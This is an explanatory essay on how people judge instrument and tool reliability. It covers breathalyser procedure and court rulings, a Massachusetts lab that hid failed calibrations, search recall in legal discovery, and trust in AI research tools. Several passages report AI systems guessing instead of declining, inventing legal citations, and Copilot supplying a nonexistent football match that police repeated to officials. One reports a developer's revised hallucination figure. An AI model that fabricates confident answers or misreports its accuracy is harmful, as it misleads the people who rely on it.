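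The observation period is the officer's most important step. The conversion to a blood level assumes that the air comes from deep in the lungs. Alcohol in the mouth, from a recent drink or a burp, adds vapour that did not come from the driver's blood. This mouth alcohol usually disappears within 9 to 11 minutes, so the general advice is to wait 15, and Delaware requires 20. With Delaware's previous model, officers had to time the wait themselves and could make mistakes. The new model stays locked until the 20 minutes are over.

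The lock enforces the 20-minute wait, but it can't ensure that anyone is watching the driver. If the driver burps quietly in the eighteenth minute, the machine will still unlock two minutes later. An officer who knows only that the rule is 20 minutes might go ahead with the test, but one who knows why the rule exists will see that the wait has to start again.

The machine has a second safeguard against mouth alcohol. During a normal breath, the alcohol reading rises and then levels off. With alcohol in the mouth, the reading rises sharply and then falls as lung air arrives, and the machine sounds an alert. Delaware therefore recommends taking dentures out but does not discard a result if the driver kept them in. Delaware still requires the full observation period.

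None of these steps catches an unusual blood-to-breath ratio. The known gas tests only the machine. The second sample comes from the same person, so the driver in the example would probably read about 0.084 both times, and the agreement would look reassuring. The operator can't measure the driver's ratio either.

### What Tennessee stopped asking

Quimbee's *Pruitt v. State*, a summary for law students, describes a 1965 Tennessee case with this same weakness. David Pruitt had killed two pedestrians with his car. At the police station, an Officer Ingle measured the alcohol in Pruitt's deep lung air and used a formula to convert the result to a blood level, which was over the limit. Nothing indicated that Ingle understood the formula. The trial court admitted the result, and the jury convicted Pruitt of second-degree murder. He appealed to the Tennessee Supreme Court.

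As Birch describes it, Tennessee's rule before 1992 required a certified operator to know the scientific technology involved in the instrument. Ingle's test did not meet that standard. It's less clear that his ignorance made the number less accurate, because the formula is a fixed multiplication, and an officer who doesn't know where 2,100 comes from will get the same answer as a chemist. But a chemist could have told the jury that 2,100 is a convention and that Pruitt's own ratio might have been different.

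In *State v. Sensing* (1992), the Tennessee Supreme Court dropped the requirement. Its reasons were that courts generally accepted properly performed breath tests, and that the new computerised instruments went through thorough testing and monitoring. An ordinary officer no longer needed an expert's background, but had to be able to testify to six things:

1. The test followed the standards and operating procedure of the Tennessee Bureau of Investigation (TBI). For this the officer has to know the rules.
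2. The officer held proper certification under those standards. This is a fact about the officer's own training.
3. The TBI had certified the instrument, which had regular accuracy tests and was working properly at the time. The officer knows most of this from other people's records.
4. Someone observed the driver for the required 20 minutes, and in that time the driver had no foreign matter in the mouth and did not drink alcohol, smoke or regurgitate. An officer can know this first-hand by watching.
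5. The officer followed the prescribed steps. This takes memory, or at least a dependable habit.
6. The printout in court is the result of this driver's test. The officer has to recognise a document.

None of the six requires the officer to know why a step exists. Only the third concerns the machine's accuracy, and it is the one the officer is least able to know.

If the prosecution shows that all six are probably true, the judge should admit the result. The defence can still attack the machine, the operator or the procedure, but only to persuade the jury to give the result less weight. *Edison*, in which Birch wrote the Tennessee Supreme Court's opinion, shows how little the officer may need to say. Officer Merlin Foister tested Jerry Edison in 1994 and got a reading of 0.12. At the hearing, he could not give the date of the last maintenance check, but he said that the TBI calibrated the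 instrument every three months and that its certificate was on display at the jail. When defence counsel asked whether he remembered following the procedures that night, he said, "Well, I'm sure I followed the procedures, but I can't remember." The court upheld the decision to admit the result. Foister had listed the steps when the prosecutor asked, and the printout showed that he had entered the required information and that the machine had run its blank and standard tests.

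The decision on the fifth item seems fair. An officer who runs the same routine every week won't remember each occasion, and a printout is better evidence than a confident memory. The third item is more of a problem, as Witt's account of the *Johnson* case shows.

Jon Johnson was one of 13 defendants who challenged how the TBI tested its fuel-cell machines. The TBI checked each new machine at five alcohol levels from 0.02 to 0.20. After that, it used a blank and a single gas standard of 0.082, in person every 90 days and automatically once a week. Checking one level is enough if the machine's response is a straight line through zero, but if the response curves, the machine could be right at 0.08 and wrong at 0.20. The TBI's supervisor said that the manufacturer had told the agency the response was linear, and that this was "on Wikipedia". She didn't know whether anyone had peer-reviewed the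 claim. The agency also had no written protocol for certifying machines at the time of the tests.

The defence had the better argument about method, but it had no example of a bad result. Its chemist, Jimmy Valentine, testified that scientists accept only calibration at several points, and that he had found no peer-reviewed article on whether fuel cells are linear. But he admitted that he had never seen one become non-linear. The manufacturer's chief executive said the same of his company's 300,000 instruments, which ran more than 25 million tests a year. A check at 0.082 also tests the machine almost exactly at the legal limit, where accuracy matters most.

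The trial judge seriously doubted whether the prosecution could meet the *Sensing* requirements, but left the question for trial. Johnson pleaded guilty, and the appeals court dismissed his appeal without deciding the question. Whichever expert was right, an officer could have truthfully testified that the TBI had certified the machine and tested it regularly.

### The failed calibrations in Massachusetts

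*Sensing* allowed officers to know less because someone else was testing the machines. In Massachusetts, the Office of Alcohol Testing, a unit of the state police crime laboratory with one supervisor and three other scientists, certified every breath tester once a year. When prosecutors needed proof that a machine worked, the office sent its records with an affidavit, and its scientists rarely had to testify about them.

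According to *Commonwealth v. Hallinan* (Gaziano, 2023), the state began using a new model, the Alcotest 9510, in June 2011. For more than three years, the office had no written protocol for calibrating it, and the scientists passed on the procedure by word of mouth. If a machine failed, they set it aside and tried again later, and they sent it to the manufacturer only if it failed a second time.

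About 600 defendants challenged the Alcotest's reliability together, and a judge ordered the office to produce all its certification worksheets. It produced 1,976 and said there were no others. Only 11 of these showed a failed calibration. The office had intentionally withheld another 432, all of which recorded failures.

The worksheets that the office disclosed gave a failure rate of about 0.6%. With the withheld ones included, 443 of 2,408 worksheets recorded a failure, or about 18%. (Even this count isn't quite complete. Hallinan's lawyers, in their *Application for Direct Appellate Review* (2022), say that a small number of the records are still missing.)

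The supervisor, Melissa O'Meara, argued that the failed worksheets proved nothing, since every machine had passed a calibration before an officer used it on a driver. The argument has some merit, because the failures happened in a laboratory and were not wrong readings of drivers. A machine that fails, is repaired and then passes a sound test may be accurate. But the office gave machines a second attempt before any repair, which made it easier for a faulty machine to pass. If a faulty machine has a 30% chance of passing each attempt by luck, a second attempt raises its overall chance to 51%. A defence expert could learn which machines had needed a second attempt only from the failed worksheets.

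The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court ruled that the misconduct had violated the rights of about 27,000 defendants. It excluded their breath tests from between June 2011 and April 2019 from any later trial. Defendants who had pleaded guilty could ask to withdraw their pleas without proving misconduct in their own cases. They did have to show that they probably would not have pleaded guilty if they had known about the misconduct. Lindsay Hallinan was able to show this. Her breath test had given a reading of 0.23, almost three times the limit, and her lawyer had told her that the reading made her case unwinnable.

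The court did not find that the 27,000 readings were wrong, and nobody knows how many were. The trial judge in the joint challenge had found that the Alcotest was capable of reliable results. The court also didn't blame the troopers who ran the tests. The prosecutors in that challenge didn't know about the withheld worksheets, so it's very unlikely that a trooper at a police station did. A trooper who knew the Beer-Lambert law, watched the driver for the full 20 minutes and followed every step would still have had no way to discover that the laboratory was hiding its failures.

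Defence lawyers made the discovery. In August 2017 an employee of the laboratory testified at a hearing about a single machine, and the judge found that the office had failed to disclose that machine's failed worksheets. At about the same time, the defendants in the joint challenge obtained hundreds more through a freedom of information request.

### Should the accused be able to examine the machine?

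In March 2025, an Irish judge ordered access to both the hardware and the software of a police breathalyser. The Irish Times' *Landmark court ruling means alleged drink drivers can inspect breathalyser machines* (2025) reported that this was a first for the country. Patrick Flanagan had given breath samples at Thurles police station in 2022 on a machine called the Evidenzer, which showed 66 micrograms, three times the limit. He appealed against his conviction and asked for his own engineer to examine the machine.

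The fullest account of that ruling is *Drink driving defendants win right to inspect Garda breathalysers*, by Horan, a former police officer who now defends drink-driving cases and welcomed the result. Judge Catherine Staines relied mainly on a 2016 Supreme Court decision. The laboratory can keep part of a blood or urine sample for the defence to test independently, but a breath sample is gone once the machine has measured it, leaving only the machine to examine. The law presumed that the printout was correct, and Staines thought the defence could not rebut that presumption without inspecting the machine.

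The prosecution appealed to the High Court, and WLR FM's *Drink drive appeals have the right to get breathalysers tested* reports its arguments. The machine cost €12,000 and might not be fit for use after an engineer had taken it apart, and doing this to every machine in the country would cost more than €1 million. The software supplier's contract did not allow the state to disclose the code. The state body responsible for the machines tested each one every six months, and supervisors checked them monthly. The body was also willing to let the defence run known quantities of alcohol through the machine under supervision.

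In August 2026, Judge Anthony Barr rejected the appeal on every ground. He agreed with Staines that if the law entitled a defendant to inspect the machine, the state should have negotiated access to the software in its contract. McCarthaigh (2026), in *DPP loses challenge to court order allowing convicted drink-driver to examine breathalyser*, reported that the ruling could affect dozens of other cases. The ruling may be narrower than some headlines suggested. According to The Irish Times' *Drink-driving defendants’ right to question breathalyser evidence upheld* (2026), defendants have a right to *apply* for a full inspection, and Flanagan's lawyers accepted that the judge could decide whether to allow one and how extensive it should be.

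Delaware's Superior Court had reached a different conclusion in Lambert Brown's case in December 2025. Brown argued that the court could not find the Intoxilyzer 9000 reliable because the prosecution had not produced its source code or the records of Delaware's changes to the software. Miller admitted Brown's result anyway. The federal government had approved the model in 2012 after eight tests, the state of Georgia had evaluated it separately, and at least 25 states used it. Delaware's own chemists checked each machine every six or seven weeks. An outside company also sent them samples of unknown strength, and they had always measured these correctly. The state's changes affected things like the on-screen steps and the waiting period, but couldn't alter how the machine calculated alcohol.

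This is a strong case for relying on certification and procedure. Testing a machine with known samples shows whether it reads 0.08 for a gas of 0.08, and is more direct than having an engineer look for faults in the code. It's also hard to see what Brown would have gained. His two samples both read 0.122, and a separate portable device had read 0.13 at the roadside. He would have needed a blood-to-breath ratio of about 1,380 to have a blood alcohol of only 0.08. The machine had passed its checks 24 days before his test and 25 days after it.

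The decision is weakest on error rates. Miller concluded that the machine had "a very low error rate" because its readings of known samples in federal tests varied by only 0.003. That figure describes how well the machine measures a prepared gas. It doesn't cover errors caused by drivers with unusual ratios, officers who look away during the observation period, or laboratories that conceal failed calibrations. Much of the evidence about the machine came from two witnesses, the manufacturer's former engineering manager and the head of the state laboratory that had chosen it.

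Tests with known samples can also miss a fault that appears only in other conditions. Flanagan's engineer, Mark Jordan, cited Volkswagen, whose cars ran software that gave false readings in emissions tests. Jordan's evidence about Flanagan's own machine was much weaker. A calibration check during the test was 11.1% lower than expected, which was within the permitted range. A machine that reads low would, if anything, help the driver, and Flanagan would have been under the limit only if his reading had been three times too high.

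The two courts don't flatly contradict each other, because the question in Miller was whether the prosecution could use the result, while the Irish judges were deciding what a defendant may do to challenge one. A court could admit the result because the machine was certified and still let the defence examine the machine. This is probably the best arrangement, given that in Massachusetts the people vouching for the machines were also helping the prosecution. Inspecting the machine would not have been enough there, because an engineer could have taken an Alcotest apart and read every line of its code without learning about the 432 worksheets. The defence needed the laboratory's records, which are also much easier to hand over than a dismantled machine.

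### What an operator can vouch for

A competent operator can vouch for what happened in the room: who gave the sample, whether the driver burped, drank or vomited in the 20 minutes before it, and whether the machine raised an alarm. These facts matter, and often no one else is there to observe them. In Brown's case, the arresting officer's body camera recorded the entire test, so the court didn't have to rely on the operator's word even for these.

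Machines that enforce each step make this part of the job easier to do well. The officer who arrested Brown had 19 years' experience, but he admitted that he had rushed a roadside test that involves tracking the driver's eyes and had not met the federal standard. Miller disregarded that test. The officer could not have started the Intoxilyzer early, because it was locked.

The operator can't vouch for the driver's blood-to-breath ratio, the software or the honesty of the laboratory, and more scientific training would not change this. *Sensing* was right that officers don't need to be chemists. But its third item calls for them to testify that the machine had regular accuracy tests and was working properly. Many officers can honestly say only that the laboratory certified the machine and that it showed no fault during the test. The person who certified it should have to testify about the rest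 and produce all the worksheets.

Some understanding of the machine is still worth teaching, and an afternoon would be enough to cover two useful lessons. Officers who know why they are watching the driver can deal with a burp in the eighteenth minute. Those who know that 2,100 is a conventional figure, something like an average, won't tell a jury that a reading of 0.084 proves a blood alcohol of 0.084.

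## Why do search tools mislead even experienced searchers?

A search tool gives a list of documents rather than a single number like a radar gun or a breathalyser, and that list can be badly incomplete even if every document on it is exactly what the searcher wanted. Nothing on the screen shows what is missing. Lawyers have had good evidence of this problem since 1985. They have found a way to measure it for one kind of search, but that method doesn't work for AI tools that answer in sentences.

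### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of the results that are relevant. Recall is the share of the relevant documents that the search found:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{relevant documents found}}{\text{all documents found}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{relevant documents found}}{\text{all relevant documents}}$$

Suppose a database contains 500 documents about a disputed contract. A search returns 125 documents, of which 100 are about the contract, so its precision is 80% and its recall is 20%. The searcher can work out the precision by reading the results. To work out the recall, they would also need to know that the search missed 400 relevant documents, and the results don't show that.

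Searchers therefore get good feedback on precision and almost none on recall. They may even mistake high precision for high recall, because a list where four out of five documents are useful looks like the result of a successful search.

### The lawyers who thought they had found three quarters

Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, measured both quantities in a real case. A company defending a large lawsuit had put just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, into STAIRS, an IBM program that searched the full text for words the user chose. The two principal defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals, who knew the case and the software, turned them into queries.

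The lawyers graded every retrieved document as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, and could have the paralegals search again as often as they liked. The lawyers had said at the start that they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents to defend the case. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that the results met this standard.

Precision was easy to calculate from the lawyers' grades. For recall, the researchers also had to find relevant documents that the searches had missed. For most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents in the database were relevant, so a manageable random sample of the whole database would have contained very few relevant ones. The researchers instead chose groups of unretrieved documents that seemed likely to contain relevant ones and took random samples from those. The lawyers graded the samples without knowing that they weren't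 results of their own searches. Because this method doesn't count relevant documents outside the chosen groups, it gives an upper limit for recall.

Across the 40 requests the researchers measured (they used the other 11 to check their methods), average precision was 79% and average recall was 20%. The lawyers believed they had found over three quarters of the relevant documents but had found about a fifth at most. Only one search reached 75% recall. In the search with the lowest recall, 2.8%, every document retrieved was relevant.

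More effort didn't help much. Recall averaged 23.9% for requests that the lawyers and paralegals had substantially revised. When a lawyer repeated five of the paralegals' searches, average recall was 15.2%, compared with 10.7% for the paralegals. Neither difference was statistically significant. Five searches are too few to rule out a modest benefit, but nothing the researchers tried came close to 75%.

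The main cause was vocabulary. For one request, the lawyers wanted everything about a particular accident, so the queries combined the word "accident" with relevant names. People who were critical of what had happened called it an accident, but those who had been involved, and were perhaps to blame, tended to write about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". A search for "accident" would miss some of the documents lawyers would most want to see. On another topic, the researchers followed a single system through five names, from "trap correction" to "air truck", before running out of time after more than 40 hours.

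The size of the database made this worse. Many single words returned more than 10,000 documents, so searchers added words to shorten the list. But a document then turns up only if the searcher thinks of each word and the document contains it. Blair and Maron give an example with two words. The searcher has a 60% chance of choosing the first word, which appears in 70% of the relevant documents, and a 50% chance of choosing the second, which appears in 60% of them:

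$$0.6 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.126$$

On these assumptions, a relevant document has about a 13% chance of turning up. With five words and every probability at 70%, the chance is below 3%. These estimates are somewhat pessimistic, because words on the same subject tend to occur together and a searcher can combine the results of several queries. But they explain how a query can return a short, clean list while excluding most of what the searcher needed.

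The lawyers' expertise didn't help them recognise bad searches. They knew the lawsuit well, and when the researchers gave them the same documents to grade again, their judgements were almost perfectly consistent. But they could judge only the documents in front of them. Before each search, they might have listed the important documents they remembered and then checked whether these came up, much as a radar officer estimates a car's speed before looking at the display. This would catch some bad searches but probably make others look better than they were, because the documents people remember are also the ones whose wording they can guess.

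Blair and Maron compare blaming the lawyers and paralegals for choosing the wrong words to selling someone a combination lock and telling them that finding the combination is their problem. Even the researchers, who had more than 40 years of relevant experience between them, thought they might have found fewer than half of the missed documents.

The 20% figure comes from two lawyers using one program in one lawsuit. Salton (1986), who had earlier reported promising results for automatic text searching, thought better weighting of search terms might have improved the results, but accepted that STAIRS was typical of the systems then in use. Search software has changed greatly since, so 20% is not a good estimate of a modern search engine's recall. But searchers still can't see what they would need to see to judge how much a search has missed.

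### The same search in six databases

Modern legal databases add synonyms to searches and rank the results, which helps users find something useful but makes it harder to know why it came up. In *The Algorithm as a Human Artifact*, Mart (2017) entered the same searches in six databases, limiting each search to the same jurisdiction so that the databases would cover much the same cases. Mart ran fifty searches and compared the top ten results, according to the Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *Mysterious Search Algorithms* (2023).

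On average, 40% of the cases appeared in only one database, and about 7% appeared in all six. In the two oldest databases, Westlaw and Lexis Advance, about 67% and 57% of the results were relevant, compared with about 40% in each of the other four. Each database's engineers had made different decisions about how many of the search terms a case must contain, how close together those terms must be and which synonyms to add. Users can't see most of these decisions, because the companies treat them as trade secrets.

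Mart's comparison doesn't measure any database's recall. If a question has a hundred relevant cases, two lists of ten could have nothing in common and both be good. But a researcher who uses one database will miss many of the cases that another would have put on the first page, and, as the ABA Journal points out, the first set of results frames the rest of the research. Mart advises running several searches in several databases. A second database can show cases that the first missed, but the researcher will still miss a case that both rank poorly.

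People sometimes notice an omission because they already know what should be there. Mart recalls that in 2009 an Amazon technician changed one setting from "false" to "true" and removed 57,000 books from the main product search. The books' authors noticed because they knew their own books existed. A lawyer looking for an unfamiliar precedent doesn't have that kind of knowledge to check the results against.

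### Sampling what the software discarded

In American lawsuits, each side has to give the other its relevant documents, and a company may have far more documents than lawyers can read. In technology-assisted review, software picks out the ones that are probably relevant, usually after lawyers have labelled some examples. A federal court in New York accepted the practice in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012). According to *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), courts have accepted it for over a decade because lawyers can measure its reliability statistically on labelled samples.

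One such measurement, often called an elusion test, estimates how many relevant documents the software threw away. Suppose there are 100,000 documents and the software selects 12,000. Lawyers read these and find 9,000 relevant, so precision is 75%. They then take a random sample of 2,000 from the 88,000 discarded documents and find 20 relevant ones, or 1%. If the rest of the pile is like the sample:

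$$\text{missed} \approx 88{,}000 \times \frac{20}{2{,}000} = 880 \qquad \text{recall} \approx \frac{9{,}000}{9{,}000 + 880} \approx 91\%$$

Another random sample would have contained slightly more or slightly fewer relevant documents. The 95% confidence interval for the share of relevant documents in the pile runs from about 0.6% to 1.5%, or roughly 540 to 1,360 missed documents. Recall is therefore probably between 87% and 94%. Even if the sample had contained no relevant documents, the lawyers could have said with 95% confidence only that the software had missed fewer than about 130.

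Reporting only that 99% of the discarded pile was irrelevant would be a mistake. Suppose the software had selected just 220 relevant documents instead of 9,000, and the sample from the discarded pile looked the same. The pile would still be 99% irrelevant, but the software would have found only 220 of about 1,100 relevant documents, a recall of 20%. In the STAIRS experiment, too, almost everything in the lawyers' discarded pile could have been irrelevant.

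The test also counts every relevant document equally. The 880 missed documents might be routine copies, or they might include the one email that decides the case, and a sample of 2,000 would probably not contain that email. Overall recall can be high even when recall on a single issue is poor. The estimate also depends on which documents the reviewers judge relevant, and it excludes documents that nobody collected.

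Within these limits, it is unusually good evidence. The lawyers can show that the search worked on the actual documents in dispute, even if they don't know how the software ranks them. Someone who doubts the figure can check it by drawing another sample.

### When the tool answers in sentences

A lawyer who asks an AI research tool whether a landlord may keep a deposit gets a few paragraphs and perhaps six citations. A conventional search would have returned a page of cases, and the lawyer might have noticed that the courts disagreed or that half of the cases were irrelevant. The AI tool has already selected the sources, and the lawyer doesn't see the range it selected from. Even precision is harder to judge, because each citation comes with a sentence explaining why it is relevant.

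A conventional search engine can rank a case badly, but it doesn't make cases up. Generative AI can cite a case that doesn't exist, or cite a real case for a point it doesn't support. These are errors of commission, meaning that the output contains a wrong statement, and a lawyer can find them by looking up the citation and reading the case.

Errors of omission are harder to catch. If the answer leaves out a controlling decision by a higher court, checking all six citations won't reveal it. Williams argues that a reviewer can find such a gap only by redoing the work that the tool was supposed to save. This is another recall problem. In document review, lawyers can check recall by sampling the discarded documents, but a written answer leaves none to sample. Many legal research tools search a database before they write, so the company that makes the tool could test the recall of that search,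 but the user usually sees only the sources that appear in the answer.

Williams gives two more reasons why the evidence for document review doesn't carry over. Checking a generated answer can take as much work as writing one, whereas a lawyer can label a sampled document at reasonable cost. An error rate also isn't always the right standard. A court may accept that a document review missed 5% of the relevant material, but it won't judge a single invented case in a brief by an error rate.

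### How often are legal AI tools wrong?

Williams also writes that statistical methods do not apply to generated documents. This is fair for a single answer, since sampling other answers cannot show what this one left out. But it is too strong for a tool as a whole, because researchers can ask it many questions with known answers and count its errors. A lawyer can use that error rate to judge how suspicious to be of the tool, but not to identify which answers are wrong.

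The best-known measurements come from two Stanford studies that share several authors. Williams reports that Dahl and colleagues found general-purpose chatbots answered questions about case law incorrectly 58–82% of the time. Magesh and colleagues found that commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to 17–33% of questions. The two ranges suggest that connecting a model to a legal database helped, but the studies used different methods, so the difference between the ranges doesn't reliably measure how much. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because the tools they tested are more than two years old; the American Bar Association was already citing the second study in July 2024.

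More recent measurements cover related tasks. Vals AI's *LegalBench* ranks general models on legal reasoning, and on 1 October 2026 the top model, Claude Fable 5, was 88.56% accurate. The benchmark's tasks include identifying the type of a contract clause and interpreting a statute. A model can do these well and still fail to find the right precedent, so the remaining 11% isn't an error rate for legal research.

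Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested whether AI systems can check citations, using legal briefs in which they had planted errors. Williams reports that the system that found the most errors caught 83% of them, but that more than half of the citations it flagged were correct. Systems reliably found cases that don't exist and names that don't match, but were unreliable at spotting wrong page references and misdescribed cases, which also take a person more work to check. Newer models did not always hallucinate less than older ones. Ordinary briefs probably contain fewer errors, so an even larger share of the flags would be false alarms.

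A third approach is to grade finished work. Harvey LAB-AA, another Artificial Analysis test listed on its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, gives AI agents 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. Graders check each piece of work against its source documents and give no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion. This is closer than an average score to how a court would react to an invented case.

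None of these newer tests repeats Magesh and colleagues' measurement on current products. Of the four legal AI studies Williams reviews, only theirs gives an error rate for commercial research tools. A lawyer choosing between two such tools in late 2026 therefore has little independent evidence about which is wrong more often, even though professional rules may require lawyers to know their tools' limits.

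### How often models guess

There is much fresher evidence on a related question, which is what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched a benchmark with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Most tests give credit for right answers and no penalty for wrong ones, so a model scores best by attempting everything. This benchmark penalises wrong answers but not refusals. Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", which is in effect a guessing rate:

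$$\text{guessing rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{questions not attempted}}$$

Leading models differed widely in the fall of 2026. The Google and Anthropic figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the OpenAI figures come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Measured in | Guessing rate |
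|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | November | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October | 4% |

The 59% rate for GPT-6.2 Astra is the share of wrong answers among the questions it failed to answer correctly, not among all its answers. Artificial Analysis ranks Astra second for accuracy, behind a model that scores 79%. Suppose Astra answers 70 questions in 100 correctly. Of the other 30, it would get about 18 wrong and give a partial answer or none to 12. Gemini 4 Argon answers about 48 in 100 correctly, gets about two wrong, and gives a partial answer or none to the other 50.

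Argon's pattern is probably safer for a lawyer, although Astra would be more useful in a quiz. If the model declines a question, the lawyer only has to run a conventional search, while a wrong answer may end up in a brief. Like an empty results page, a response of "I don't know" also gives the user some warning that the search has failed. Users lose many of those warnings when a model guesses more than half the time.

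Such figures go out of date quickly, and a newer model sometimes has a higher rate. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut the rate from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. On the revised version of the test, GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 50% in October, and its successor had a rate of 59% three weeks later. The rate also depends on how hard the model is set to think. Gemini 4 Carbon guesses 11% of the time at its high setting but 4% at medium, and a lawyer may not know which setting a legal product uses.

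The choice of test matters even more. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which the company then changed. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 51% for the same model in the same month. A buyer who sees a hallucination rate in a brochure needs to ask which questions the model was given and what the rate is a percentage of.

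The Artificial Analysis rates cover business, science, health and other fields as well as law, and the test measures what a model can recall. A research tool that looks up cases before answering might guess much less often than the model it uses would on its own. It might also misread the cases it finds, and a recall test would not detect that error.

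## What do people learn from using a tool, and what do they miss?

Professionals who can't find an independent error rate for a tool still form an opinion of it by using it. They learn fastest from failures that are obvious and come to light quickly. They learn much less about errors that look like good work, because someone who accepts one usually never finds out. A user can therefore understand a tool's obvious faults but misjudge the rest.

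### How trust changes with use

People usually have expectations of a tool before they use it. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues had students search photographs for a camouflaged soldier, with advice from an automated aid. The students first assumed the aid was reliable, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable. The experimenters thought that people expect machines to be almost perfect, so they notice mistakes more than correct answers. Telling the students why the aid might err raised their trust and reliance again, even when this was unwarranted.

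Trust also takes time to recover. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Trust, Control Strategies and Allocation of Function in Human-Machine Systems*, had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant, choose between manual and automatic control, and rate their trust as they went along. Trust fell when the plant developed a fault, and returned only gradually after the fault had gone. In their statistical model, trust after each run depended partly on trust after the previous run, as well as on faults and on how well the plant had performed. The carry-over alone gives a simplified picture of recovery:

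$$\text{trust still missing after } k \text{ good runs} = \text{initial loss} \times r^k$$

Here $r$ is the share of the loss that persists from one run to the next. If $r$ is 0.6 (an invented figure), someone who loses 40 points of trust is still 24 points down after one good run and about 5 points down after four.

It can be sensible to regain trust slowly, since one good run doesn't prove the fault is fixed. But good runs can rebuild trust only if the person keeps using the tool. A lawyer who gives up on a poor early version never sees the good runs that would change their mind.

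The order in which people see a tool's successes and failures also affects their trust. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust and the Impact of First Impressions with Intelligent Systems*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) varied whether people met a system's errors early or late. People who knew the subject lost trust if the errors came early, and the effect lasted for the rest of the session. If they saw correct outputs first, they adjusted their trust as they went along. Novices relied on the system too much because they couldn't recognise its errors.

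Outside the laboratory, many people say that seeing errors hasn't changed their trust. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland or Austria, about hallucinations, the false but plausible answers ChatGPT sometimes gives. Among those who used such tools, 68% had encountered hallucinations, 18% said they hadn't and 14% weren't sure. Unchanged trust was reported by 49%, a small loss by 20% and a significant loss by 31%. Ryser and colleagues conclude that people adjust their trust to the situation. That may be true of many of them, but the survey didn't compare anyone's trust with the tool's accuracy. People whose trust didn't change could have been sceptical already or could have learned nothing. Some participants seem to have lost trust only when the survey showed them an example.

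When asked about checking, 38% of participants said they always verified what the tool told them, 51% did so selectively and 11% never did. One participant wrote, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me". This saves time, but it gives the user a biased sample of the tool's errors. Suppose a tool gives 20 wrong answers and only five of them look odd. A user who checks only those five will find five errors and may conclude that their instincts are good. The user never finds the other 15, and so can't learn from them.

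Sometimes people learn that a tool was wrong only after its error has caused harm. *Will AI tools make better police officers?* (Karanasios, 2026) describes how West Midlands Police in England decided to stop fans of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from attending a match in Birmingham in November 2025. The force's evidence included disorder at an earlier match against West Ham United, but that match had never taken place. The information came from Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and senior officers repeated it in safety meetings and in evidence to members of parliament. Anyone could have looked up whether the match happened, but the claim didn't seem to need checking.

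### Noticing errors and leaving them in

People who know that a tool makes mistakes may still fail to remove them. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people with little knowledge of AI writing assistants to write a cover letter with one. Half watched a four-minute video about how to use the assistant. The others watched a nine-minute version that also explained how the assistant produced its suggestions. The experimenters planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

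People who saw the longer video understood the assistant better and found it easier to use, but their letters contained more mistakes. They also accepted more faulty suggestions per word they wrote. Rismani and colleagues suggest that people who felt they understood the assistant may have trusted it too much, which would fit Dzindolet's finding about explanations.

The evidence for this is fairly weak. The analysis of accepted suggestions was exploratory, and 67% of the short-video group were native English speakers, compared with 42% of the other group. Statistical checks didn't point to native language as the cause, but they could easily miss an effect in a sample of 48. A pilot with eight people had found the opposite result, with faulty suggestions making up 22% of those accepted after the short video and 11% after the long one.

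One result appeared in both groups and doesn't depend on the videos. Participants in each group told the interviewers that they had noticed mistakes in the suggestions. Some avoided or corrected the faulty suggestions, but others apparently left the mistakes in. None of those others described doing this, so they may not have known. These errors were also the easiest kind to recognise, in a short letter that each writer wanted to get right.

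### What does a clean record prove?

A doctor who has used a drafting tool 60 times without noticing an error might reasonably feel confident in it. The record proves less than it seems to. Let $p$ be the share of outputs that contain an error, and $d$ the share of those errors that the doctor notices. The chance of noticing nothing in $n$ uses is $(1-pd)^n$. To find the highest error rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence, we set this chance to 5%:

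$$(1-pd)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{nd} \approx \frac{3}{nd}$$

If the doctor notices every error, $d$ is 1 and the limit is $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 60 uses with no noticed errors, the limit on the error rate is 5%. If the doctor notices only one error in three, the limit is 15%.

| Uses with no error noticed | Limit if the user notices every error | Limit if the user notices one in three |
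|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 15% |
| 300 | 1% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

These are upper limits, so the true rate may be much lower. A clean record does rule out a very bad tool. If 20% of outputs were wrong, even a doctor who noticed only one error in three would have less than a 2% chance of noticing none in 60 uses.

Users don't know their own $d$. A clean record looks the same to someone who checks carefully and to someone who notices almost nothing. If $d$ is zero, a clean record sets no upper limit on the tool's error rate, however long the record gets.

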